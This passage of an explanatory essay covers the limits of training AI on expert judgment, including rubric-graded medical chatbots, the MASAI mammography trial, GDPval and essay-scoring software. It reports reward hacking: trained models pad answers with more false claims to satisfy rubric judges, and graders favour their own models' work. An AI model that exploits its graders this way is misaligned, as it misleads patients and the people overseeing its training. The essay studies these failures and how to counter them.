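Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this effect in the medical model that they had trained with the strong judge. They showed the panel models pairs of answers to the same question, one from before training and one from after. With the rubric in front of them, the panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. These are their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7:

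| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is what the rubrics rewarded. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. A physician can easily list six facts that a good answer should contain, but can't list every false or irrelevant statement it might add. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Answers that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to make more claims and more false claims, though not a higher proportion of false ones. The number of false claims still matters because a patient has to act on the whole answer.

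This evidence has limits. When judging without a rubric, the panel had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medicine, but it favours the original model's shorter answers. No physician compared the two models' answers, and the researchers ran each training setup only once.

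The training rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection generated by language models, and physicians might have written better ones. HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to correctness and to things an answer should avoid. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics can't explain the smaller drop, because the model had not trained on them and the judges did not see them. It is still unknown whether physicians' rubrics would prevent the padding.

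Another of their results suggests why rubrics are still useful. When the researchers gave the untrained model the rubric as instructions, the panel awarded its answers 75% of the available weight. Training under the weak judge never got the medical model above 38% without the rubric in its instructions. Part of the difference is that many criteria state the fact the answer should contain. But it also suggests that the model could often write what an expert wanted when its instructions specified it.

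### Remedies tried in 2026

The simplest remedy is a better judge. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B cut the drop in overall quality, measured without the rubric, from 2.26 points to 0.95. But better judges cost more, and training requires a grade for every answer at every step.

An easier precaution is to stop training in time. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became without it. This gap should shrink as the model learns to do what the rubric requires without being shown it. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, and measuring it required no outside judge. But under the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until training ended, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when it judged without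 the rubric. The method can therefore show when a model has stopped learning the rubric, but not that the rubric is incomplete.

Other researchers have tried to make the rubric harder to exploit. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes exploitation as overfitting to a single version of the criteria, which suggests that varying them might help. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) varied the criteria by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They scored all the answers to a question on the same reduced rubric so that the answers could be compared fairly.

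If each criterion has a 50% chance of dropping out, an answer that leads other answers by 6 points on one criterion keeps either its whole lead or none of it. An answer that leads by 1 point on each of six criteria has the same average lead, 3 points, but its lead falls between 2 and 4 points 78% of the time. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a much less dependable reward than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

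They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and a stronger model then graded its answers to 1,000 HealthBench questions. Without dropout, the score peaked at 31.2% and averaged 28.2% late in training. With half of the criteria dropped, it peaked at 31.5% and averaged 30.1%. Dropout raised late scores by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science, depending on the size of the model. It slowed the decline but didn't prevent it, and a developer who could stop at the peak would gain very little from it. But finding that peak requires the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much per word as GPT-4o-mini, so dropout may still be useful.

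A method that did the opposite gave more weight to the criteria on which the model's answers differed most. It averaged 27.0%, worse than using no remedy. Yang and colleagues suggest that it concentrated training on the criteria the model was learning to exploit.

Dropout can't add missing criteria to a rubric. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to add them before training begins. One language model writes a bad answer that satisfies every criterion, another confirms that the answer is bad, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. This cycle repeats up to seven times. In the paper's example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France only requires the answer to be Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The revised rubric also requires the correct location.

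Repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Models trained on the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The tests covered general tasks, not medicine. Medicine would be harder because the method can add a warning about ibuprofen only if one model mentions the drug and another identifies the danger.

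Experts could check a rubric before anyone trains on it. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at this in finance. Specialists graded about 100 rewritten search queries and explained their grades. The researchers turned these explanations into four criteria and tested the rubric against the specialists' judgements before using it. The final reward also included an automatic measure of whether the search had found a passage containing the answer, so satisfying the rubric was not enough. Few questions to a medical chatbot come with such an automatic check, but mammogram readings can eventually be checked against patients' later outcomes.

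### Learning from confirmed cancers

Developers can train mammography software on old images from women whose later diagnoses they know. The software learns to estimate whether an image shows cancer. Developers do not need to ask radiologists which of two readings is better, and they do not use a reward model to predict radiologists' opinions.

This difference matters most when radiologists share a mistake, because a model of their judgement would copy it. Software trained on diagnoses can learn that a faint pattern matters even if every radiologist overlooks it. Similarly, in Goldberg's study, the formula fitted to diagnoses beat the models of clinicians' judgement.

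However, diagnoses still depend partly on radiologists. A woman normally has a biopsy only if a radiologist notices something suspicious. If both readers pass her mammogram, a cancer will go unrecorded unless it is found some other way. Many are found as interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening but before the next is due. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* puts them at around 30% of cancers in screened women. They are often aggressive, and *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* describes their rate as a key measure of a screening programme's quality.

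An interval cancer does not prove that anyone misread the screening mammogram, because the tumour may have grown after the screening or been invisible on the image. Experts have to re-examine the image to judge whether the first readers made a mistake, so even this outcome depends on expert opinion. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, collected the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers. Two experienced radiologists sorted them into images with no sign of cancer, images with minimal signs, and images on which the first readers should have seen it. They also checked whether the AI software had marked the right place.

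Testing screening software on interval cancers, which screening missed, can reveal a weakness that results on other cancers hide. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* tested an older and a newer version of a commercial system that rates each examination from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers the figure hardly changed, at 44.5% and 45.0%.

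### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested the older version of that system on Swedish women between April 2021 and December 2022. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two equal groups and later excluded 19 from the analysis. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, the software first scored each examination for risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also gave the radiologists decision support while they read.

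At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the AI did not replace the reviewer. The software's score determined which mammograms needed a second reading, and this cut the number of readings by 44%. If a tenth of the examinations score 10 and are read twice, 100 women need 90 + 2 × 10 = 110 readings instead of 200, or 45% fewer.

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the interim analysis of 80,033 women found that screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. The analysis of all the women confirmed the increase in detected cancers. The final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026),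 counted the cancers that appeared within two years.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial mainly aimed to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on interval cancers, and it did. The 12% reduction is less certain, with about 82 interval cancers with AI support against 93 without it, and a rough 95% interval from 35% fewer to 19% more. Gommers and colleagues, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), say the trial was too small to establish superiority, though they think the results suggest a benefit. Invasive interval cancers were also 16% lower and, as AusDoc reports, large ones were 21% lower, but these differences are based on even fewer cases.

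Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening finds, counting the interval cancers as missed. The rates in the table give

with AI: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 81%

without AI: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) = 74%

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, describes this increase as statistically significant. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, a measure called specificity.

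This is better evidence than any of the rubric studies offer. Random assignment made the two groups of women alike, and most of the interval cancers would have been found regardless of anyone's opinion of the software. The mammograms, like Enron's emails, did not come from a model trained to score well.

However, MASAI tested the risk scores and decision support together, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the benefit. It also cannot show whether radiologists will read as well after years of relying on both. In another study, ScreenTrustCAD, the software acted as an independent third reader alongside two radiologists who could not see its results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that three readers did better than the conventional two. That arrangement adds a check without removing a radiologist, so it loses the saving in radiologists' time.

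Outcomes of this kind are slow and expensive to collect, whereas a developer can grade thousands of chatbot answers against rubrics in an afternoon. Recruitment for the trial ended in December 2022 and the final results appeared in January 2026, by which time a newer version of the software existed. Only about one woman in 150 had a cancer that was found at screening or in the following two years, so the trial needed more than 100,000 women.

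### Harmless cancers and unasked questions

Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to surgery or other treatment that the woman did not need. A biopsy can confirm that a tumour is cancer, but not that it would have harmed her. Training software on biopsy results therefore rewards it equally for finding harmless and deadly tumours.

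The sensitivity figures have the same flaw, because every harmless tumour the software finds raises the measured sensitivity. If 1.0 of the 6.4 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group were harmless, leaving them out would lower sensitivity from 81% to 5.4 / (5.4 + 1.55) = 78%.

In MASAI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group than in the control group, and the AI group had 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. That is about seven extra diagnoses for each interval cancer avoided. Some of the other extra cancers were probably dangerous tumours that the next screening would have found later, when they were harder to treat, and some may have been harmless. The expert panel argues in its position paper that the benefit is real, since most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Earlier detection should find more tumours like these,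 but harmless invasive tumours could fit the same description. Longer follow-up would help show whether the AI had mostly found cancers earlier. If it had, the control group's later screenings should find many similar cancers and narrow the difference.

An outcome label also covers only the outcome that somebody chose to record. A mammogram may show calcified arteries, a possible sign of heart disease that a radiologist could mention to the woman's doctor. Software trained only to predict breast cancer is not rewarded for detecting them, and a trial that counts only breast cancers would not show that they were missed.

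A single line in a rubric could cover the arteries, if the physician who wrote it thought of them. Another could cover whether the radiologist explained the risk of overdiagnosis, which a model can't learn to do from biopsy results. But a rubric rewards what a physician believes is good practice, and if the profession is wrong about that, a model can meet every criterion and still harm patients.

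Outcomes are also harder to use for advice than for images. A biopsy taken soon after a mammogram shows what was already in the breast when the radiologist read the mammogram. If the man with the headache goes to the emergency department and his brain scan is clear, the advice to go was still right, because the risk justified it. If he stays at home and recovers, the advice to stay will look right even though it was wrong. To learn from such outcomes, developers would need to know what happened to many similar patients who received different advice.

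## Work that no later outcome checks

A brain scan can show whether a patient with a headache has bleeding in the brain, but for much professional work, no later result shows whether the expert was right. When investors turn down a business proposal, nobody finds out what the company would have earned. No later event shows whether a critique of a philosophical argument was sound. Developers who train a model on reviews of such work have to rely on experts' opinions both to train the model and to test it.

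### Nine experts, one at a time

The referees who split 60/40 were a problem because one reward model had to represent all of them. An alternative is to build a separate model for each expert. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, with nine experts who had scored business proposals for a research competition. AI systems had written the proposals from patents. Three experts were researchers in language technology and six worked in the IT industry. The scores covered technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, customers' need for the product, market size and competitive advantage.

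Lin and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, and tried four ways of making it score like a particular expert: prompting it with only a description of the task, adding a few of the expert's scored proposals to the prompt, fine-tuning the model (training it further) on the expert's scores, and editing the model. Model editing changes selected weights directly, and researchers mostly use it to correct single facts. A prediction counted as right only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

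| Expert | Task description only | With examples | Fine-tuned | Edited | Change when the edit included the expert's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34% | 42% | 34% | 34% | +2.0 points |
| B | 23% | 44% | 44% | 32% | −2.9 |
| C | 2% | 11% | 29% | 23% | −2.3 |
| D | 9% | 30% | 46% | 20% | 0.0 |
| E | 18% | 23% | 22% | 23% | −3.5 |
| F | 15% | 23% | 28% | 28% | −0.8 |
| G | 15% | 19% | 31% | 32% | −13.3 |
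| H | 14% | 30% | 33% | 34% | −3.3 |
| I | 14% | 22% | 34% | 39% | −4.3 |

Even with the best method for each expert, accuracy ranged from 23% for expert E to 46% for expert D. Starting accuracy varied more, from 2% to 34%. Lin and colleagues take this to mean that some experts judge much less like the model than others do.

Part of that distance may come from a difference in how harshly the model and the expert score. Random guesses would match about 20% of scores on a five-point scale and 10% on a ten-point scale, so a model that matches 2% is probably using a different part of the scale from the expert. If an expert gives three proposals 2, 3 and 4 and the model gives them 3, 4 and 5, they rank the proposals identically but none of their scores match. Lin and colleagues did not report whether their models ranked proposals correctly, which an investor choosing among them would want to know.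 They also did not report how many scores a model would match by always giving the expert's most common score.

The experts were not very consistent themselves. When they rescored some of the proposals about three months later, they gave the same score only 37.5% of the time. A model that matches 46% of an expert's scores does better than that, but the edited models missed by two points or more in 42% of cases, whereas the experts' scores never changed by more than one point. Lin and colleagues do not say how many proposals the experts rescored. All the percentages they give for the rescoring are exact eighths, so the number could be as small as eight.

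The model's accuracy also depended on which quality it was judging. Across experts and rounds of editing, accuracy averaged between 33% and 36% for technical validity, market size and specificity, but only 10% for competitive advantage, 6% for customers' need and 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues explain that a reader can judge the first three from the proposal itself, while the others require outside knowledge or a view about what matters. That makes sense for innovativeness, since judging whether an idea is new requires knowing what already exists. It fits market size less well, because they had earlier listed it among the qualities that often depend on outside knowledge.

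### Criteria that experts may be unable to state

After the scoring, each expert filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria for each quality and their reasons for the scores they gave some example proposals. The basic edit in the table used only the expert's background and some scored examples. Adding the criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, and by about 3 points on average across all nine, although Lin and colleagues had expected it to help the model imitate the expert. Adding the reasons as well brought the average loss to about 5 points.

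One explanation they offer is tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it into words. An investor may have learned to distrust proposals that are vague about who will pay, without noticing it. If someone asks for her criteria, she writes "large market, clear advantage", but half the proposals she turns down also meet those criteria.

Tacit criteria would be a serious problem for rubrics, which can contain only what people manage to write down. They are less of a problem for the original form of RLHF, which learns from verdicts, as Goldberg's formulas did. Fine-tuning on scores also did fairly well here, averaging 33%, compared with 16% for the task description alone.

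But the experts may have stated the wrong criteria even though they were able to state the right ones. They wrote them after scoring the proposals, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the answers may be rationalisations. If an expert's standards had shifted in the meantime, she could describe her current standards perfectly, and a model given that description could still fail to match her old scores.

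The editing method could also have lowered accuracy. Lin and colleagues tested the criteria only in edits, not in an ordinary prompt or in fine-tuning, and a technique for correcting facts may work less well for inserting several paragraphs of advice. A simple control would be to insert another expert's criteria, or irrelevant text of the same length. If that lowered accuracy just as much, the result would have nothing to do with what experts can put into words. Larger and newer models might also use written criteria better than the 8-billion-parameter model tested, and Lin and colleagues caution that other models may respond differently.

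The losses were also small. Judging by the exact percentages, most experts seem to have had between about 40 and 125 test scores. If so, the model got one fewer score right with the criteria added for two of the seven experts, two or three fewer for another four, and eight fewer for expert G. If the criteria made no difference, at least seven of the eight changes would still be in the same direction about 7% of the time.

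So this is weak evidence that experts can't state their criteria. It is still a good reason to check stated criteria against an expert's scores before training on those criteria, as the finance researchers did with their rubric for search queries. To separate the explanations, researchers could have experts write their criteria before scoring anything, then test whether a colleague who has read them predicts the scores better than one who hasn't.

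### Professionals comparing finished work

The tasks in OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* are much closer to professionals' usual work than reviewing business proposals written by a machine. To build it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked practitioners in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, engineers and estate agents, to write tasks based on their own work. The practitioners had an average of 14 years' experience. Each task includes a request, often some reference files, and a finished product, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet, that takes a professional about seven hours on average to produce.

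Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's product with the human one, without being told which was which. Each model produced three versions for each of the 220 tasks in the public set, and three graders judged each version, so every model received 1,980 verdicts. A comparison took more than an hour on average, while Christiano and colleagues' contractors took a few seconds.

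A verdict counts as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues measure agreement between two graders as

agreement = average of (1 − |first verdict − second verdict|)

Agreement counts as 0 when two graders reach opposite verdicts, and as one half when one calls a tie and the other has a clear preference. Two professionals judging the same work reached 70.8% agreement. An automated grader that OpenAI trained, based on GPT-5, reached 65.7% agreement with the professionals.

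Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. Agreement among professionals was 20.8 points above that level, and the automated grader's agreement with them was 15.7 points above it, or about three-quarters as much. Patwardhan and colleagues instead stress that the grader was only 5 points behind the human figure.

Even 50% may be too low a baseline for chance agreement. If professionals preferred the human's work to a weak model's 80% of the time, two graders who ignored the work and picked the human's product at that rate would agree on 68% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the less capable models, whose work was easier to tell apart from the human's and won less often. Part of the 70.8% may therefore come from easy cases. Agreement was lower when both products were good, which is when an expert's judgement matters most.

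The automated grader also agreed less closely with professionals when it judged work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own answers. This is a problem for a company that wants to use the grader in training, because the grader would have to judge work from those same models. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from automated grading, for instance because the grader had no internet access or could run only Python.

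OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes the grader as less reliable than experts and says the company does not use it to replace them. The announcement also mentions an experimental version of GPT-5 that improved on GDPval after further training, but gives no details of the reward.

The professionals partly rewarded presentation. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its slide decks had serious formatting errors. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted the model to convert its documents to images and inspect them, the squares disappeared, the share of bad slide decks fell to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Clients would want slides without errors, but the higher win rate does not mean that the model's analysis improved. Unless a reward model fitted to these preferences also used the graders'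 written reasons, it would have to learn from the verdicts alone how much each one depended on layout and how much on argument.

GDPval scores have since risen quickly. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the human's work in 47.6% of comparisons. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported 84.9% for that model and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score somewhat above 50%, but 84.9% is well above that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 flagship, lists no GDPval score among its results for professional work.

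That doesn't mean models can do 85% of these jobs, because every task comes with its full context and the benchmark leaves out work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, conversations with other people or proprietary software. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that high scores on such self-contained tasks would not imply that AI could automate whole professions. The graders also didn't learn what happened to the work. A professional may prefer a brief that a judge would later reject, and the other graders may well prefer it too because they trained in the same profession.

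### A judge for philosophical criticism

Philosophy is even harder to check by its results, because it has no client and no product that anyone could use. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model to rate critiques of arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety strategy. Human experts had already rated the critiques for a test of how well models reason about such subjects, and the researchers wanted to know whether those ratings could also be used for training.

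They chose Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and had it answer with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing out any reasoning. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so the researchers could average over the digits:

rating = sum of (digit × probability of that digit)

If the model gives 6 a probability of 20%, 7 a probability of 50% and 8 a probability of 30%, the rating is the weighted average, 7.1. This method takes one step of computation and gives the same result every time. It also requires only ratings from experts, whereas training a model to reason its way to a rating would have required them to write out good reasoning for each critique.

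The researchers trained the model's probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so that a near miss was penalised much less than a distant one. Training the average directly would have let the model predict a rating of 4.5 by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9, as if a middling critique were either worthless or perfect.

They split the data into training and test sets in five ways. The ranking error, a weighted measure of how often the judge puts two critiques in the wrong order, fell on all five splits. The trained model closed about half the gap between the original Qwen model and Claude Opus 4.8. On one split, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the data and to 0.053 in a longer run of twelve passes. The longer run used only 262 critiques, far fewer than the number of comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed,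 though those models were much smaller and far less capable before training.

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In the test set for one of the splits, the expert had rated 58 model-written critiques at 0.1 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. The original Qwen model gave these an average of 0.72 and rated 29% of them at 0.9 or higher. After training, it rated none of them that high. Before training, it had overrated bad critiques by people less often, rating 10% of 42 at 0.9 or higher. This difference may be partly due to the researchers' use of judge models to filter the model-written critiques, which may have favoured those that models tend to overrate.

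This error is worth removing from a judge that might later serve as a reward model. If 17 of 58 worthless critiques get top marks, a model in training can earn a high reward by producing more like them. It is encouraging that the trained judge gave top marks to none of the 58, but this doesn't prove that it never would. If it still gave top marks to 2% of worthless critiques, there would be a 31% chance of seeing no errors in a sample of 58. A model that wrote thousands of critiques in training would come across many of these errors.

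The judge might also have learned to recognise models' writing style rather than the quality of their arguments. To test this, the researchers had the critiques reworded, and the trained judge kept its advantage. On Mandarin translations, it did worse than the original model on two of the five splits, though on the split with the longer training run its error on the translations also fell by almost half. So the judge had not just memorised phrases, but it could still be using a cue that rewording doesn't remove, such as a preference for critiques that attack one premise over those that list several objections.

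Nobody has yet trained a model to write critiques that this judge rates highly. The researchers call this the next step and expect a major challenge to be reward hacking, in which a model exploits a judge's weaknesses. They don't report how closely two experts agree about these critiques. If one philosopher with firm views supplied most of the ratings, the judge could have reached a lower error partly by learning that philosopher's taste.

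### Collecting fresh feedback during training

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a model against a judge of this kind and kept correcting the judge during training. They used two tasks. In the first, which came from alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), Claude Haiku 4.5 read a research proposal and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, which one researcher should be able to finish in about a week. In the second, a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories.

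An expert wrote a detailed report on each plan it reviewed and scored the plan from 0 to 100. This expert was Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger language model that stood in for a human researcher (Claude Opus 4.1 did the same for the stories). Expert reports were treated as scarce, so a weaker model supplied the reward during training. In the first version of the method, the loop for the research plans went as follows:

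1. Haiku writes new plans, and the expert reviews a sample of them.
2. A strong model turns ten of the expert's reviews into a rubric for the weaker judge. It does this ten times, and the three rubrics whose scores best follow the expert's become the reward.
3. Haiku trains against this reward for 50 steps.
4. The expert scores 100 new plans. If the average has held up, training continues. If it has clearly fallen, the model has over-optimised, and the loop returns to the first step.

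Ye and Benton compared the results with a model trained directly on the expert's scores, which took up to about 100,000 of them. They measured

performance gap recovered = (score after training − score before) / (score with direct expert training − score before)

For the research plans, direct training added 18 points, so a method that adds 9 points recovers 50%.

| Method | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) | Short stories (Qwen3-8B) |
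|---|---|---|
| Weaker judge, never corrected | 39% | 8% |
| Rubrics rewritten during training | about 35%, with 30 times fewer expert samples | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer |
| Judge fine-tuned on fresh expert reports | 100%, with 10 times fewer | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer |

Rewriting the rubrics helped with the stories but not with the research plans, where the uncorrected judge did slightly better. Ye and Benton still used the expert to find the point at which the uncorrected judge's scores stopped being useful, so for the plans, the expert's time in this version mainly helped them know when to stop. They also used most of the expert samples to check for over-optimisation and choose between rubrics, not to write them.

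The second version worked much better. Ye and Benton fine-tuned the weaker judge to write a report like the expert's before giving a score. This judge was more robust under training, so they updated it with new reports at regular intervals (every 250 steps for the research plans) instead of waiting for signs of over-optimisation.

The written reports were important. With the stories, Ye and Benton also trained a judge on the expert's scores alone, using as many samples as in their largest fine-tuning run. The writing model began to over-optimise against it within 200 steps of every update. When they gave the judge the expert's comments without the scores, it learned as much as from the full reports. A score of 62 doesn't show whether the plot or the prose was at fault, so the judge may wrongly learn to reward length. A comment that the ending contradicts the opening makes that mistake much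 less likely.

This seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' finding that criteria and reasons made a model worse at imitating an expert. But Ye and Benton's expert commented on each piece of work just before scoring it, whereas Lin and colleagues' experts described their standards afterwards. The methods and the experts also differed. A language model writes its comments just before its score, so the score may follow from them more closely than a person's score follows from the reasons she gives.

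Fresh feedback mattered, as it did for Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent, because the model's work changed as it trained. Ye and Benton took the judges from successive rounds of the story experiment and used each to train a new writing model from scratch. The judges from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap, but the first-round judge, which had seen only the untrained model's stories, did not. All three judges agreed with the expert about equally well on the untrained model's stories, but the later two agreed better on stories written after several hundred training steps.

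The savings may still leave too much work for people. In the smaller of the two fine-tuned versions for research plans, the judge needed 3,000 expert reports at the start and another 1,500 at each update. If each report took a researcher half an hour, the first batch alone would take 1,500 hours.

The method also may not work as well with human experts. Claude Opus and Claude Haiku come from the same company and probably learned from similar data, which may make it easier to train one to judge like the other. Unlike a human expert, Opus isn't affected by fatigue or changes of opinion over three months, although its scores for the same story varied by 4 or 5 points. Ye and Benton acknowledge that a model is a simplification of a human expert. They also ran each method only once or twice.

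Recovering 100% of the gap means only that Opus rated the plans as highly as those of a model trained directly on Opus's ratings. No human researcher judged the plans, and nobody ran the experiments. The direct training that set the 100% mark was also an imperfect standard. When it went on too long, the model's outputs lost their variety, and Ye and Benton had to decide for themselves when to stop.

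### What fresh feedback can repair

Repeated expert feedback can correct a judge whose judgments have drifted from the expert's. If Haiku learns to write long lists of control experiments because the weaker judge rewards them, the expert can object to them in the next batch of reports, and the updated judge stops rewarding them. But new reports can't correct an error that all the experts share.

Suppose alignment researchers all overrate plans that use a popular test of honesty in language models, because they think it measures lying when it actually measures how well a model remembers facts. They give a plan that uses the test 70 points when it deserves 60. The judge gives the plan 60 at first, but it learns from the researchers' reports to give 70, so its agreement with them improves. Haiku then learns to put the test into nearly all its plans because those plans score higher. The researchers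 overrate these plans too, so their next reports appear to confirm that the plans are getting better.

Every measurement in these experiments would improve as well. The judge would match more of the researchers' scores exactly, agree with them more often about which of two plans is better, make fewer ranking errors and help recover more of the performance gap. These measurements all compare a model with expert opinion, and the experiments have nothing like Goldberg's diagnoses to show that the opinion is wrong.

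A single dissenter would help reveal an error the other reviewers share. If one researcher in five gives the plan 60 and the others give it 70, the average is 68, so if she is right, a judge trained on the average still learns most of the error. Someone who kept the five sets of scores separate, as Lin and colleagues did with their nine experts, could notice the difference and ask her about it. Her scores alone don't show whether the test is flawed or she has misunderstood it, but her explanation might.

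Research plans allow a partial check. Each should take one person about a week, so a laboratory could run 20 of them in about 20 weeks of one person's time. It would learn which plans were impossible to carry out and which gave results too noisy to interpret. But it would miss that the honesty test measures memory, because experiments using the test would run smoothly and produce clear numbers, and the researchers reading the results would be people who believed in the test.

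## What a review does beyond its verdict

An automated reviewer could match experts on every item in a test and still be a poor replacement for them. The test usually covers work that wasn't written for that reviewer, and it compares verdicts one item at a time. It can't show how authors will behave once they know what the software rewards, or what happens when the same software reviews everything in a field. It also leaves out who is responsible for a wrong verdict and what happens to experts who no longer review.

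### Essays written for the software

Examiners have used software to mark essays for decades. Ellis Page, who developed the idea in the 1960s, acknowledged that a computer could not tell whether a student had chosen words aptly. But it could count the words that were not on a list of common ones, and students with better diction probably used more of them. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) argues that the method has hardly changed. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the Graduate Record Exam, uses its E-rater software to add up weighted features such as grammatical errors, word length and sentence variety. ETS chose the weights that best reproduced human markers' scores, much as Goldberg fitted his formulas to clinicians' ratings.

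Software of this kind agrees well with human markers. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.7 million written answers from the state's reading tests, which a different program marked. On short answers, two human markers gave the same score 84.8% of the time on average, and the software matched the final human score 87.1% of the time. The comparison slightly favours the software, because experts had settled some of the disputed human scores and the engineers had fitted the software to some of the same answers. When scoring the ideas in students' essays, the software also agreed with a human marker about as closely as a second human did.

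Les Perelman, a writing specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to know how such software would score an essay that made no sense. In 2014, he and three students met once a week for four weeks to build the BABEL Generator, which turns one to three keywords into pages of grammatical nonsense, such as "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" Perelman submitted 38 of the essays to ETS's practice website, where e-rater scored them on a scale of 1 to 6. Every essay scored at least 4, and 16 scored 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long.

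ETS confirmed the problem and then built a detector for it. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generated 106,239 nonsense essays, most of which e-rater gave a 4 or 5. They trained a classifier that separated nonsense from genuine essays without error in a test on 41,260 essays. Of 434,656 essays from real examinations, it flagged only 90, and human markers had given all but one of those the lowest score or no score. (The paper's abstract gives 76 flags, the figure for one of the five tasks.) Cahill and colleagues also note that in high-stakes tests such as the Graduate Record Exam, an essay goes to expert markers if e-rater's score is far from a human marker's. Perelman's nonsense would therefore probably not have earned a 6 there.

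Perelman replied that the detector solves a problem that doesn't exist, since no student can run BABEL in an examination hall. Students can, however, memorise long words and pad their paragraphs. He cites a study by ETS's own researchers, who found that e-rater scored essays from mainland China over half a point higher than human markers did, on average. They suggested that coaching schools might be partly responsible. The software gives a high score to a polished passage recited from memory, while a human marker may notice that it is off topic. Perelman also mentions another possible explanation, which is that e-rater misses many mistakes with "a" and "the".

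In another ETS experiment, researchers replaced up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer ones, and 80–90% of the essays kept the same score. That is reassuring about small changes, but a well-coached student can change much more than 5% of the words.

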